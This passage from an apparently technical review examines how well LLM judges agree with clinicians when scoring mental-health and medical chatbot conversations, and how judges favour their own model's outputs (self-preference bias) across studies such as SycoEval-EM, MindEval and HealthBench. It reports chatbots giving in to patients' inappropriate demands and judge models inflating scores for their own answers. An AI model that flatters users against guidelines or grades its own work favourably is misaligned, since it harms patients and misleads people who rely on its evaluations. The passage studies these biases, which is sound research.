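All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company whose team built the test. They trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations, so clinicians elsewhere might well agree less. Agreement also varied by chatbot. As a judge, GPT-4o had an alpha with the clinicians' majority of 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The clinicians were also most consistent with each other on GPT-4o's conversations. In practice sessions, they had found chatbots with longer, many-sided answers harder to rate. These differences are uncertain because there were only 30 conversations per chatbot.

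*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a still simpler measure, whether the doctor gave in to the patient. Nineteen models played emergency doctors, and a simulated patient spent ten rounds demanding a CT scan, antibiotics or opioids that guidelines advised against. Three judge models then voted on whether the doctor had agreed to the request. Two physicians independently read 95 of the conversations. Their κ values with the panel were 0.957 and 0.936, and their κ with each other was 0.936. These values correspond to two or three disagreements in 95 conversations.

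A doctor who didn't give in could have refused properly, refused badly, or avoided the question. The panel did less well here.

| Outcome in 95 conversations | Physician A | Physician B | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper refusal | 47 | 42 | 53 |
| Avoidance | 5 | 10 | 0 |

For proper refusals, the panel's κ with the physicians was 0.87 and 0.77, compared with 0.90 between the physicians. The voting rule caused part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled seven conversations as avoidance, a number between the two physicians' counts, but GPT-4o mini and Grok-4 Fast never used the label and so outvoted it. Researchers use panels to cancel out the quirks of individual judges, but here most of the judges shared the same quirk. Peng and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect the main result, the acquiescence rate, but someone using the same panel to look for doctors who dodge questions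 would conclude that there weren't any.

### Whole therapy sessions

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) uses much broader criteria, including clinical competence, professional conduct and the therapeutic relationship. Each is scored from 1 to 6 for a whole conversation. Twenty simulated patients each talked to three chatbots, and four psychologists and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the conversations.

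Kendall's τ between the judge's average scores and each psychologist's ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, compared with 0.12 to 0.39 between psychologists. Pombal and colleagues also checked how often two raters preferred the same chatbot when comparing two that had talked to the same patient. The judge and a psychologist agreed 56% to 77% of the time, and two psychologists agreed 53% to 76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

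Pombal and colleagues describe these correlations as moderate to high by the standards of machine translation research. The judge did as well as another psychologist would have, but some pairs of psychologists barely agreed on which chatbot was better. Someone who wanted a second opinion on one conversation would therefore get little from either the judge or another psychologist. The study reports only measures of ranking, not agreement on the level of the scores, although the researchers chose Claude over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because its scores were distributed most like the psychologists'.

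At the other extreme, *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing* (2026) reports high agreement for CBT and motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons to change. GPT-4.1-mini played both patient and therapist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored the therapist on 9 criteria for motivational interviewing and 11 for CBT. Sixteen people scored ten sessions of each therapy. Gemini's ICC(2,1) with their average scores was 0.959 for motivational interviewing and 0.934 for CBT.

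Only three of the sixteen raters were physicians. The researchers recruited the other thirteen through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required only that English be their first language. It is also easy to agree closely with the average of sixteen people. The median ICC between each rater and the average of the other fifteen was 0.944 for motivational interviewing and 0.877 for CBT, so the judge was only somewhat closer to the consensus than a typical rater was.

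The sessions were also unusually easy to tell apart. The researchers instructed the therapist model to act as a novice, an intermediate or an expert. The novice was told to be directive, listen little and give advice too early, while the expert did everything the scoring form rewards. Given the judge's typical error of about half a point, an ICC of 0.959 implies that the motivational interviewing scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many of them must have been near the ends. If the sessions had been more alike and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same errors would have given an ICC of about 0.68. A supervisor whose trainees are fairly similar should expect an ICC closer to 0.68.

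The same judge also scored 133 transcripts of counselling videos already labelled high or low quality, and classified 91.7% of them correctly. However, 110 were labelled high quality, so rating every transcript as high quality would have been correct 82.7% of the time. The judge identified 18 of the 23 low-quality sessions.

Real therapy sessions are harder to score. *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies the working alliance, which is how far counsellor and client agree on goals and on how to reach them, and how strong their bond is. The dataset contains 859 text sessions with real clients. Three annotators scored 79 of these on 12 questions, and their agreement (ICC) was 0.76 for goals, 0.66 for the approach and 0.65 for the bond. The scores from the best judge, GPT-4 with detailed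 guidelines and an instruction to cite evidence, correlated with the annotators' scores at about 0.50.

The guidelines are the most useful part of this study. For each score on each question, they describe what a reader should find in the text and how often, with 3 as the neutral starting point. Over three rounds of revision, the ICC among the people developing them rose from 0.53 to 0.66. Genovese and colleagues report that detailed guidelines also raised the models' average correlation by about 24%. On whether counsellor and client liked each other, GPT-4's correlation rose by 76% compared with minimal guidance.

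The 79 sessions involved only eight clients and four counsellors, so they provide less independent evidence than 79 unrelated sessions would. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so a current judge might do considerably better than 0.50.

### Does the kind of criterion explain the differences?

The results come in several statistics, and they don't all respond to a judge that is consistently too lenient.

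| What the judge scored | Statistic | Does constant leniency lower it? | Judge and humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, averaged by system | Consistency ICC | No | 0.26 to 0.95 | Not in main results |
| Single replies, averaged by system | Absolute-agreement ICC | Yes | 0.12 to 0.92 | Not in main results |
| Response to suicide risk | Krippendorff's α | Yes | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.77 |
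| Giving in to a patient | Cohen's κ | Yes | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Broad quality of therapy | Kendall's τ | No | 0.16 to 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Motivational interviewing and CBT skills | ICC(2,1) | Yes | 0.96 and 0.93 | 0.87 and 0.77 |
| Working alliance | Pearson's r | No | About 0.50 | ICC of 0.65 to 0.76 |

Li and colleagues, in their 2026 review of LLM judges in healthcare, report these statistics separately for the same reason. Thirteen studies report correlations with experts, which range from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. Another group of 13 reports the share of matching labels, with a median of 0.83, and ten report κ, with a median of 0.78. Some of the individual figures overstate a judge's overall agreement with experts. The 0.94, for instance, is for one of the five dimensions on which that judge scored conversations.

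The working-alliance result and *MindEval*'s are both near the bottom of the review's range. *MindEval*'s average τ of 0.27 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.4 if scores follow a bell curve. This fits the review's finding that the lowest correlations are mostly for open-ended counselling and for clinical text scored on many dimensions. In one of the studies it covers, GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on counselling replies. GPT-4 reached 0.92 on a test of clinical skills modelled on medical schools' practical exams.

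A natural explanation is that judges agree with clinicians more about behaviour that is defined and visible in the text than about empathy or the relationship. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single study, where the texts and raters stay the same. In *SycoEval-EM*, agreement with the physicians was lower on whether a refusal was appropriate than on whether the doctor gave in. In a study by Diekmann and colleagues, described by Genovese and colleagues, five open models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts' label 97.6% of the time for agreement with scientific consensus, but only 48.6% for empathy. The first figure is easy to reach because good answers were so common, but the models also caught nearly all of 35 answers that the researchers had deliberately made false.

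The safety results complicate this explanation. Judges were poor at ranking chatbots on safety in MentalAlign-70k but agreed well with clinicians in VERA-MH, so the topic alone can't account for the difference. One reason may be that MentalAlign-70k uses a single 1-to-5 rating to cover both following mental health guidelines and avoiding harmful suggestions, whereas VERA-MH uses questions about particular failures. Another may be that safety varied more in VERA-MH, where clinicians rated 31% of the chatbots' behaviour as best practice and 24% as potentially very harmful, while nearly everything in MentalAlign-70k was safe. The two studies also differ in judges, raters and statistics, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

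The working-alliance study better separates the effect of the question's form from that of its topic, because only the guidelines changed. Whether two people like each other is hard to observe directly, yet GPT-4's scoring improved a great deal when the guidelines described which signs to look for. This suggests that empathy and rapport are hard to score partly because rubrics tend to leave them undefined. Even with a good rubric, they may still be harder to score than acquiescence, since the people who developed the guidelines agreed only moderately about the bond.

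Agreement on a relational criterion can also be high because the transcripts are easy to score. The judge's overall ICC for motivational interviewing was 0.959, and the criteria included empathy and acceptance. But a lack of empathy is easy to recognise in a therapist instructed to lecture the patient.

These comparisons often use few human raters, with two physicians in one study, three annotators in another and four psychologists in a third. Many of the raters had also learned to score the way the judge was instructed to. The VERA-MH clinicians trained on the rubric together, and the working-alliance annotators helped write theirs. Agreement in such a study shows that the model and people who know the rubric well apply it similarly. An experienced therapist who had never seen the rubric might rate the same sessions quite differently.

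## How self-preference is measured and what may cause it

Several of the judges described so far graded text generated by the same model: GPT-4 in the Patient-Ψ study, Gemini 3.8 Flash in *TeleMedBench* and GPT-4o in VERA-MH. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than it deserves. It is hard to measure because someone first has to establish what score the output deserves.

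### G-Eval's test with human and model summaries

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval itself for this kind of bias. They used news articles that freelance writers and GPT-3.5 had each summarized. Human annotators had already judged which summary was better or whether the two were equally good. Liu and colleagues then used G-Eval with GPT-4 to score all the summaries.

GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries a higher average score than the human summaries in all three groups, including the one where the annotators preferred the human summary. The gaps were small, since all six averages lay between 3.75 and 4.

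Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that good summaries are hard to tell apart, as even the annotators' agreement was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07. The other is that a model may interpret the criteria the same way when it writes and when it judges. If it treats a certain kind of summary as coherent, it will tend to write that kind and also score it highly.

Because agreement was low, other annotators might have sorted the articles quite differently, and the human summaries in the group where people "preferred" them may not have been much better than those in the other groups. That weakens the most striking part of the result, which is that GPT-4 favoured the GPT-3.5 summaries even in that group. But noise among annotators doesn't explain why GPT-4 tended to score the GPT-3.5 summaries higher in every group. Either those summaries were slightly better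 on the criteria, or GPT-4 was biased towards them.

GPT-4 also didn't write any of these summaries. Liu and colleagues assumed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write alike, which is plausible for two OpenAI models. But the test included no summaries from another developer's model, so it can't distinguish a preference for the same model family from a preference for model-written text in general.

### Three things in one score

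An invented example shows how a judge's raw scores can mix real quality, a general preference for model-written text and self-preference.

| Who wrote the text | Experts | Judge | Judge minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
| Another developer's model | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| The judge's own model | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

The judge scores its own model's text 0.8 points above the person's. The experts also rate it 0.2 points higher, so that part of the gap is deserved. Relative to the experts' scores, the judge favors the other developer's model over the person by 0.3 points, which is a preference for model-written text. It favors its own model by a further 0.3 points, and only this last part is self-preference. Researchers with neither expert scores nor text from another model would see only the 0.8-point gap and could not separate these three parts.

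*Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting a trusted "gold" judgment from the score a judge gives its own answers, which gives 0.5 in the table. On a 1-to-5 scale, the result would also include any leniency the judge shows to every text. *Play Favorites* (2025) accounts for such general differences between judges by comparing the judge with an independent one in a regression, and it still found evidence of self-preference and family preference.

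### Do judges recognise their own text?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they can identify it. The paper uses "self" in a practical sense and doesn't claim that a model has any notion of itself.

Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news collections. Each model then compared pairs of summaries, one of its own and one by another model or a person. In one task it had to pick the summary it had written, and in another the better summary. GPT-4 picked its own summary 73.5% of the time in the first task. When shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, GPT-4 nearly always answered no, even for its own summaries.

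All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human, but this comparison again mixes self-preference with a general preference for model-written text. The researchers had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but they point out that when two models judged the same pair, each sometimes preferred its own summary, so at least one of them must have been wrong.

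Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on examples of one task. After training on pairs from 500 articles, both models identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across training runs, a model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Training on one news collection had the same effect on summaries from the other.

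Better summaries don't explain this, since the judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that the training itself didn't create the link. But both tests ask the model to choose between the same two summaries, so any training that makes it more likely to choose text with some feature of its own writing would raise both scores. The researchers accept that their experiments support a causal link but don't prove it.

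They also labelled each summary with its source. When they swapped the labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as their own, but on only one of the two collections.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the label from the writing more thoroughly. Ten models each chose 20 sentences for a story from a ready-made list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The choices still differed between models, but the wording couldn't reveal which model had made them. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

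Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt labeled it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

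This is a good reason to leave the author's identity out of the judge's prompt, though it doesn't show that judges recognise unlabelled text. The effect may depend on the criterion. When the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

### Familiar wording and perplexity

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the wording is what the model itself would have predicted. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. If a text has n tokens, and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to pₙ as it read along, then

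perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of a text. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfectly predicted text would have a perplexity of 1.

To measure self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their formula compares how often the judge agrees with the voters when its own answer won and when it lost:

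bias = P(judge picks its own answer, if people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer, if people preferred that one)

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (0.94). They preferred the other model's answer in 278 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 of them (0.42). The difference between these proportions, 0.52, is GPT-4's bias, the highest of the eight judges. Three of the other judges had slightly negative values.

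In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

The formula can exaggerate bias when one model is usually better, because it treats every vote as correct. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time.

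| | Voters chose GPT-4's answer | Voters chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer really is better | 855 | 95 |
| The other answer really is better | 5 | 45 |

A perfect judge would agree with the voters in 855 of the 860 cases in the first column, but in only 45 of the 140 in the second. Its measured bias would be 0.99 − 0.32 = 0.67, even though it has none. GPT-4's answers won about 88% of the votes in the real data, so voters' mistakes could account for much of the 0.52.

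The perplexity results don't depend on this formula. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and checked how often the judge and the human voters chose each answer. Four of the six open models tested favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than the voters did. For most of the models, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. All the models gave their own answers lower perplexity on average, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

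The researchers couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias. The evidence is also correlational, and predictable answers may have other qualities that raise their scores. If the explanation is right, however, it matters for simulated patients whichever model plays them. A judge might score a patient with odd, halting speech lower than one who uses phrases that are predictable to a language model.

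The experiment by Chae and colleagues provides little evidence about whether familiar wording causes self-preference, because every selection used the same ready-made sentences. They consider their results evidence against familiarity as a cause, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that disguising the wording with synonyms reduced self-preference. Having the judge paraphrase the competing answer made self-preference stronger, even though both answers were then in the judge's style. The paper suggests that once the styles match, the judge favours the answer it agrees with. A judge that got a question wrong may find the same mistake convincing no matter who wrote it, which is a different problem from favouring its own writing.

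### Questions with right answers

To find out when a judge is justified in preferring its own answer, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks with answers that a computer can check. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. For the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right, the researchers calculated two figures:

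legitimate share = own correct answers picked / all own answers picked

harmful rate = own wrong answers picked / all cases where only the other answer was right

A judge's legitimate share and harmful rate can both be high. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 90 of 100 such cases, and it picks its own answer in all 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Its legitimate share is 90/98, or 92%, and its harmful rate is 8/10, or 80%.

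Strong models fit this description. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97.3% and a harmful rate of 86.2%. The harmful rate is an average across seven opponents, and five of the seven results are exactly 100%, which suggests that each of those five is based on very few cases. The general pattern is better supported. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, but on maths and factual questions they were more likely to prefer their own answers when those were wrong.

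Reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful rate. The table shows the results for maths.

| Judge | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

The first two columns compare the same model without reasoning and with step-by-step reasoning. For the last column, Chen and colleagues used related models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Those models judged their own answers, so the mistakes they could overlook were also different. The first two columns therefore give cleaner evidence about the effect of reasoning.

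### Comparing a judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

A high harmful rate still doesn't prove that the judge favours its own work. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a baseline to account for this. They start with a question on which the judge's own answer lost to another model's answer, which they use as the reference. An answer key or a test determines which answer lost for maths, code and multiple-choice questions, while other language models determine this for open-ended tasks. They then record the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer over the reference.

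They then find a third model whose answer to the same question also lost to that reference. They substitute this answer for the judge's own and record the probability again. Neither answer now comes from the judge, so its vote can't reflect a preference for its own text. Subtracting the second probability from the first and averaging over the questions gives the self-preference that remains:

remaining bias = P(vote for own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer)

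Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave its own losing answers a 37.6% chance of winning its vote on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to a chatbot, and gave other models' losing answers a 32.7% chance. Only the difference of 4.9 percentage points depends on who wrote the answer, but earlier methods would have counted the whole 37.6% as harmful self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier sets of experiments and found that the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results remained statistically significant. The average conceals large differences between judges:

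| Judge and task | Vote for own losing answer | Remaining bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general requests | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general requests | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Negative results also raise the average, because they count as reductions of more than 100%. The 89.6% figure matches the mean of the published results, excluding the four for news summaries. Capping reductions at 100% would lower that mean to about 85%.

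GPT-4's result was −22.8 on one of the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues used and −17.8 on the other. These results do not show that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries. The substitute summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's even though they also lost to the reference.

This is a general weakness of the baseline on open-ended tasks, where two losing answers can differ a lot in quality. In one check of their matching, Roytburg and colleagues excluded substitutes from the judge's own family, which barely changed the results. In another, on the tasks with right answers, they used only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. This removes much of the effect of shared beliefs, because the judge should be about equally likely to accept the same mistake from either model. Eight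 of the eleven judges then showed no preference for their own version, while three large models still favoured it by 8 to 13 points.

The researchers attribute the part of the effect that disappears to "evaluator uncertainty", citing their finding that judges' votes were about equally uncertain whether or not one of the answers was their own. Some of these errors could still come from judges that were confidently wrong. Either way, a judge that overrates bad answers equally, whoever wrote them, is unreliable but isn't favouring itself.

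Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias that remains. They describe the results as inconsistent, but their figures are a little more encouraging. The remaining bias was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 comparisons, although the sets of questions differed. The exceptions include two Qwen models on maths, one of which had its remaining bias rise from −2.8 to 18.4 points. Reasoning probably helps many judges, but researchers can't assume it will help a particular one.

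The baseline removed an average of 99% of the bias on maths, but less on open-ended tasks (79% for general requests and 68% for questions about truthfulness). Grading a simulated patient is more like the open-ended tasks. However, all these tests used pairwise comparison, so they don't show how many points self-preference would add to a 1-to-5 score.

### Some judges favour other models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant instead. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 general requests on a scale of 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Three human experts grouped some of the hardest cases by quality, and their groupings agreed with this classification for 79.8% of the pairs.

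Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times and subtracted how often it chose a particular answer both times when neither was its own.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose a given answer by another model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
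| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 (as published) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. The bias of two versions of DeepSeek-V3 differed by 0.2, so even a closely related model's bias does not reliably predict a judge's own.

The subtraction removes only the average effect of style among the other models' answers, not preferences for style altogether, as Yang and colleagues say. If a judge scores short answers higher and its own model writes the shortest ones, it will still appear to favour itself, even though it would score equally short answers from any other model just as high. For a team comparing simulated patients, this would be as unfair as a real preference for its own answers, but hiding the author's name would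 not remove it.

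## Self-preference in medical and counselling evaluations

In tests on medical answers, many judges favoured those from their own model even when scoring with detailed rubrics. Such rubrics might still limit self-preference, because a judge that only has to decide whether a reply mentions a crisis line has fewer ways to favour its own model than one that rates the whole reply from 1 to 5.

### Yes-or-no criteria that a program can check

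Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models from five families answer the same prompts. Each model then judged all the answers, including its own, one yes-or-no criterion at a time. The researchers took only the criteria that an answer had really failed and measured how often the judge passed it anyway, which they call overestimation. They then compared two rates:

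ratio = overestimation of the judge's own answers / average overestimation of answers from other families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Leniency alone doesn't raise the ratio, because a judge that is lenient with every model has a high rate in both the numerator and the denominator.

On two of their benchmarks, a program can check every criterion. One of these, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas. Eleven of the twelve judges passed their own failures at a higher rate than failures from other model families, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. Qwen 3 235B, for example, passed 80% of its own failures and 62% of those from other families, a ratio of 1.30. Very lenient judges can't show much self-preference on this measure. Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of the failures from other families, so its ratio could not have gone above 1.04.

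On the other benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the judge reads a program and predicts whether it passes a particular test. Eight judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 had by far the highest, at 20, because it wrongly predicted a pass for 38% of the tests its own programs failed, but for only 1.9% of the tests other models' programs failed.

The ratio of 20 reflects more than favouritism, because GPT-5 writes good code and its remaining mistakes are hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, on tests that both had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12. A majority vote of five judges, only one of them GPT-5, still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as failures by models from other families, so the other judges must have missed many of GPT-5's mistakes too.

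Pombal and colleagues also compared formats on IFEval, using only the open models. Pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than yes-or-no criteria did, but a single overall score produced about the same amount as the criteria. This suggests that replacing 1-to-5 scores with a checklist would not reduce self-preference, although the overall score in this test was the fraction of criteria met, which is more mechanical to judge than realism.

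More reasoning didn't lower the ratio either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used high reasoning effort instead of the default, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. It made half as many errors overall, so it may still have made fewer in its own favour.

### Medical criteria that need judgment

HealthBench is a benchmark for medical chat assistants, with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by people. Each criterion has a weight, and an answer loses points if it meets a criterion with a negative weight, such as being too wordy. Because no program can check these criteria, Pombal and colleagues treated the majority vote of five judge models, one from each family, as the correct verdict.

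The table shows results for seven of the twelve judges. The last column shows how many points, on a 100-point scale, each judge raised its own model's total score, after the researchers subtracted that judge's average leniency towards all the models.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Other families' failures passed | Ratio | Shift in own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.6 |
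| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.0% | 31.1% | 0.80 | +2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.2 |

Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher than the panel did and GPT-5 12.5 points lower. The panel had scored the two models 47.7 and 71.2, so they would have come out level with Gemma as the judge. Some of this is poor judging, since a judge that passes about half of all failures will pull the scores of weak and strong models together. But model family evidently mattered as well, because Gemma raised the two larger Gemma models by 5.8 and 8.5 points and the two Llama models, which had even lower scores from the panel, by only 0.5 and 1.6.

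Five of the twelve judges lowered their own scores, so the tendency for judges to raise them is weaker than the clear pattern Pombal and colleagues describe. GPT-5's shift of 4.6 points is more worrying than most of the others because GPT-5 is an accurate judge that people use, and a shift that large could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or each other on HealthBench. They were less likely to overlook failures in their own answers than in other models' answers. Their answers were weak, so their failures might have been more obvious, but the ratios were still below 1, at 0.71 and 0.82, when they were compared only with models of similar quality. But on LiveCodeBench the same two judges had ratios of 1.34 and 1.17, so a Llama judge isn't always safe to use on Llama text.

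Using a panel as the reference also hides some of the bias, because the panel includes the judge's own family. When the researchers excluded that family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

They then used a regression to find which criteria showed the strongest self-preference. Judging its own answer raised a judge's odds of giving an undeserved favourable verdict. The factor by which the odds rose was 6.5 times as large for criteria on the theme of communication as for criteria with no theme, though this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.1 to 38. The ratio was about 2.1 for emergency referrals and for global health. Self-preference was only slightly stronger on negative criteria (1.08). Theme aside, it did not clearly differ between criteria that assessed how well an answer communicated and those that assessed its accuracy, or with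 what a criterion assessed in general.

### Eight judges rank the same medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service, and then served as a judge. For each question, a judge received all eight answers in random order without the models' names, scored each from 0 to 5 on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

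The simplest measure is the Own-Answer Win Rate, the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers. But the other judges also tended to rank Opus first, so the quality of its answers may explain most of that rate.

Answer Rank Bias avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

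If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 3. An answer's quality does not add to the bias, because it is the same whoever ranks the answer. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published win rates and biases.

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other judges | Answer Rank Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
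|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. This includes the two Qwen judges, which look unbiased on win rate because their answers seldom beat another model's. Opus's answers already averaged second place, so its bias could hardly have exceeded 1 place, and its score of 0.97 doesn't show that it is a third as biased as Sol, which scored 2.94.

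On the rubric, by contrast, Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, presumably because it tends to give low scores. It still ranked those answers near the top.

Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking without a rubric on 100 of the questions. The average bias was 1.26 places, practically the same as with the rubric, and seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers. They conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. Their experiment tests this only in part, because the judges were told that their ranking need not follow their rubric scores. It shows that including criteria in the prompt doesn't help, but it doesn't show that a ranking computed from the scores would be just as biased.

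On 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the models' names hidden and 1.15 with them revealed, so hiding the names did not reduce it. Chae and colleagues had found that the label "your own selection" raised scores, but a model's name is a weaker cue, since a judge may not connect the name with itself.

The researchers also had the eight models play the doctor in 200 conversations based on published teaching cases. Mistral Small 3.1 always played the patient, so that the patient was never related to a judge, and the judges rated only the doctor. The average bias ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the judges read more of the conversation. This was about half the bias for single answers, but it was positive for every judge at every length.

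### Could uncertain judges produce the same result?

Roytburg and colleagues controlled for judges that can't tell which answer is better by having the same judge assess another model's equally poor answer. Answer Rank Bias lacks this control because it compares different judges on the same answer.

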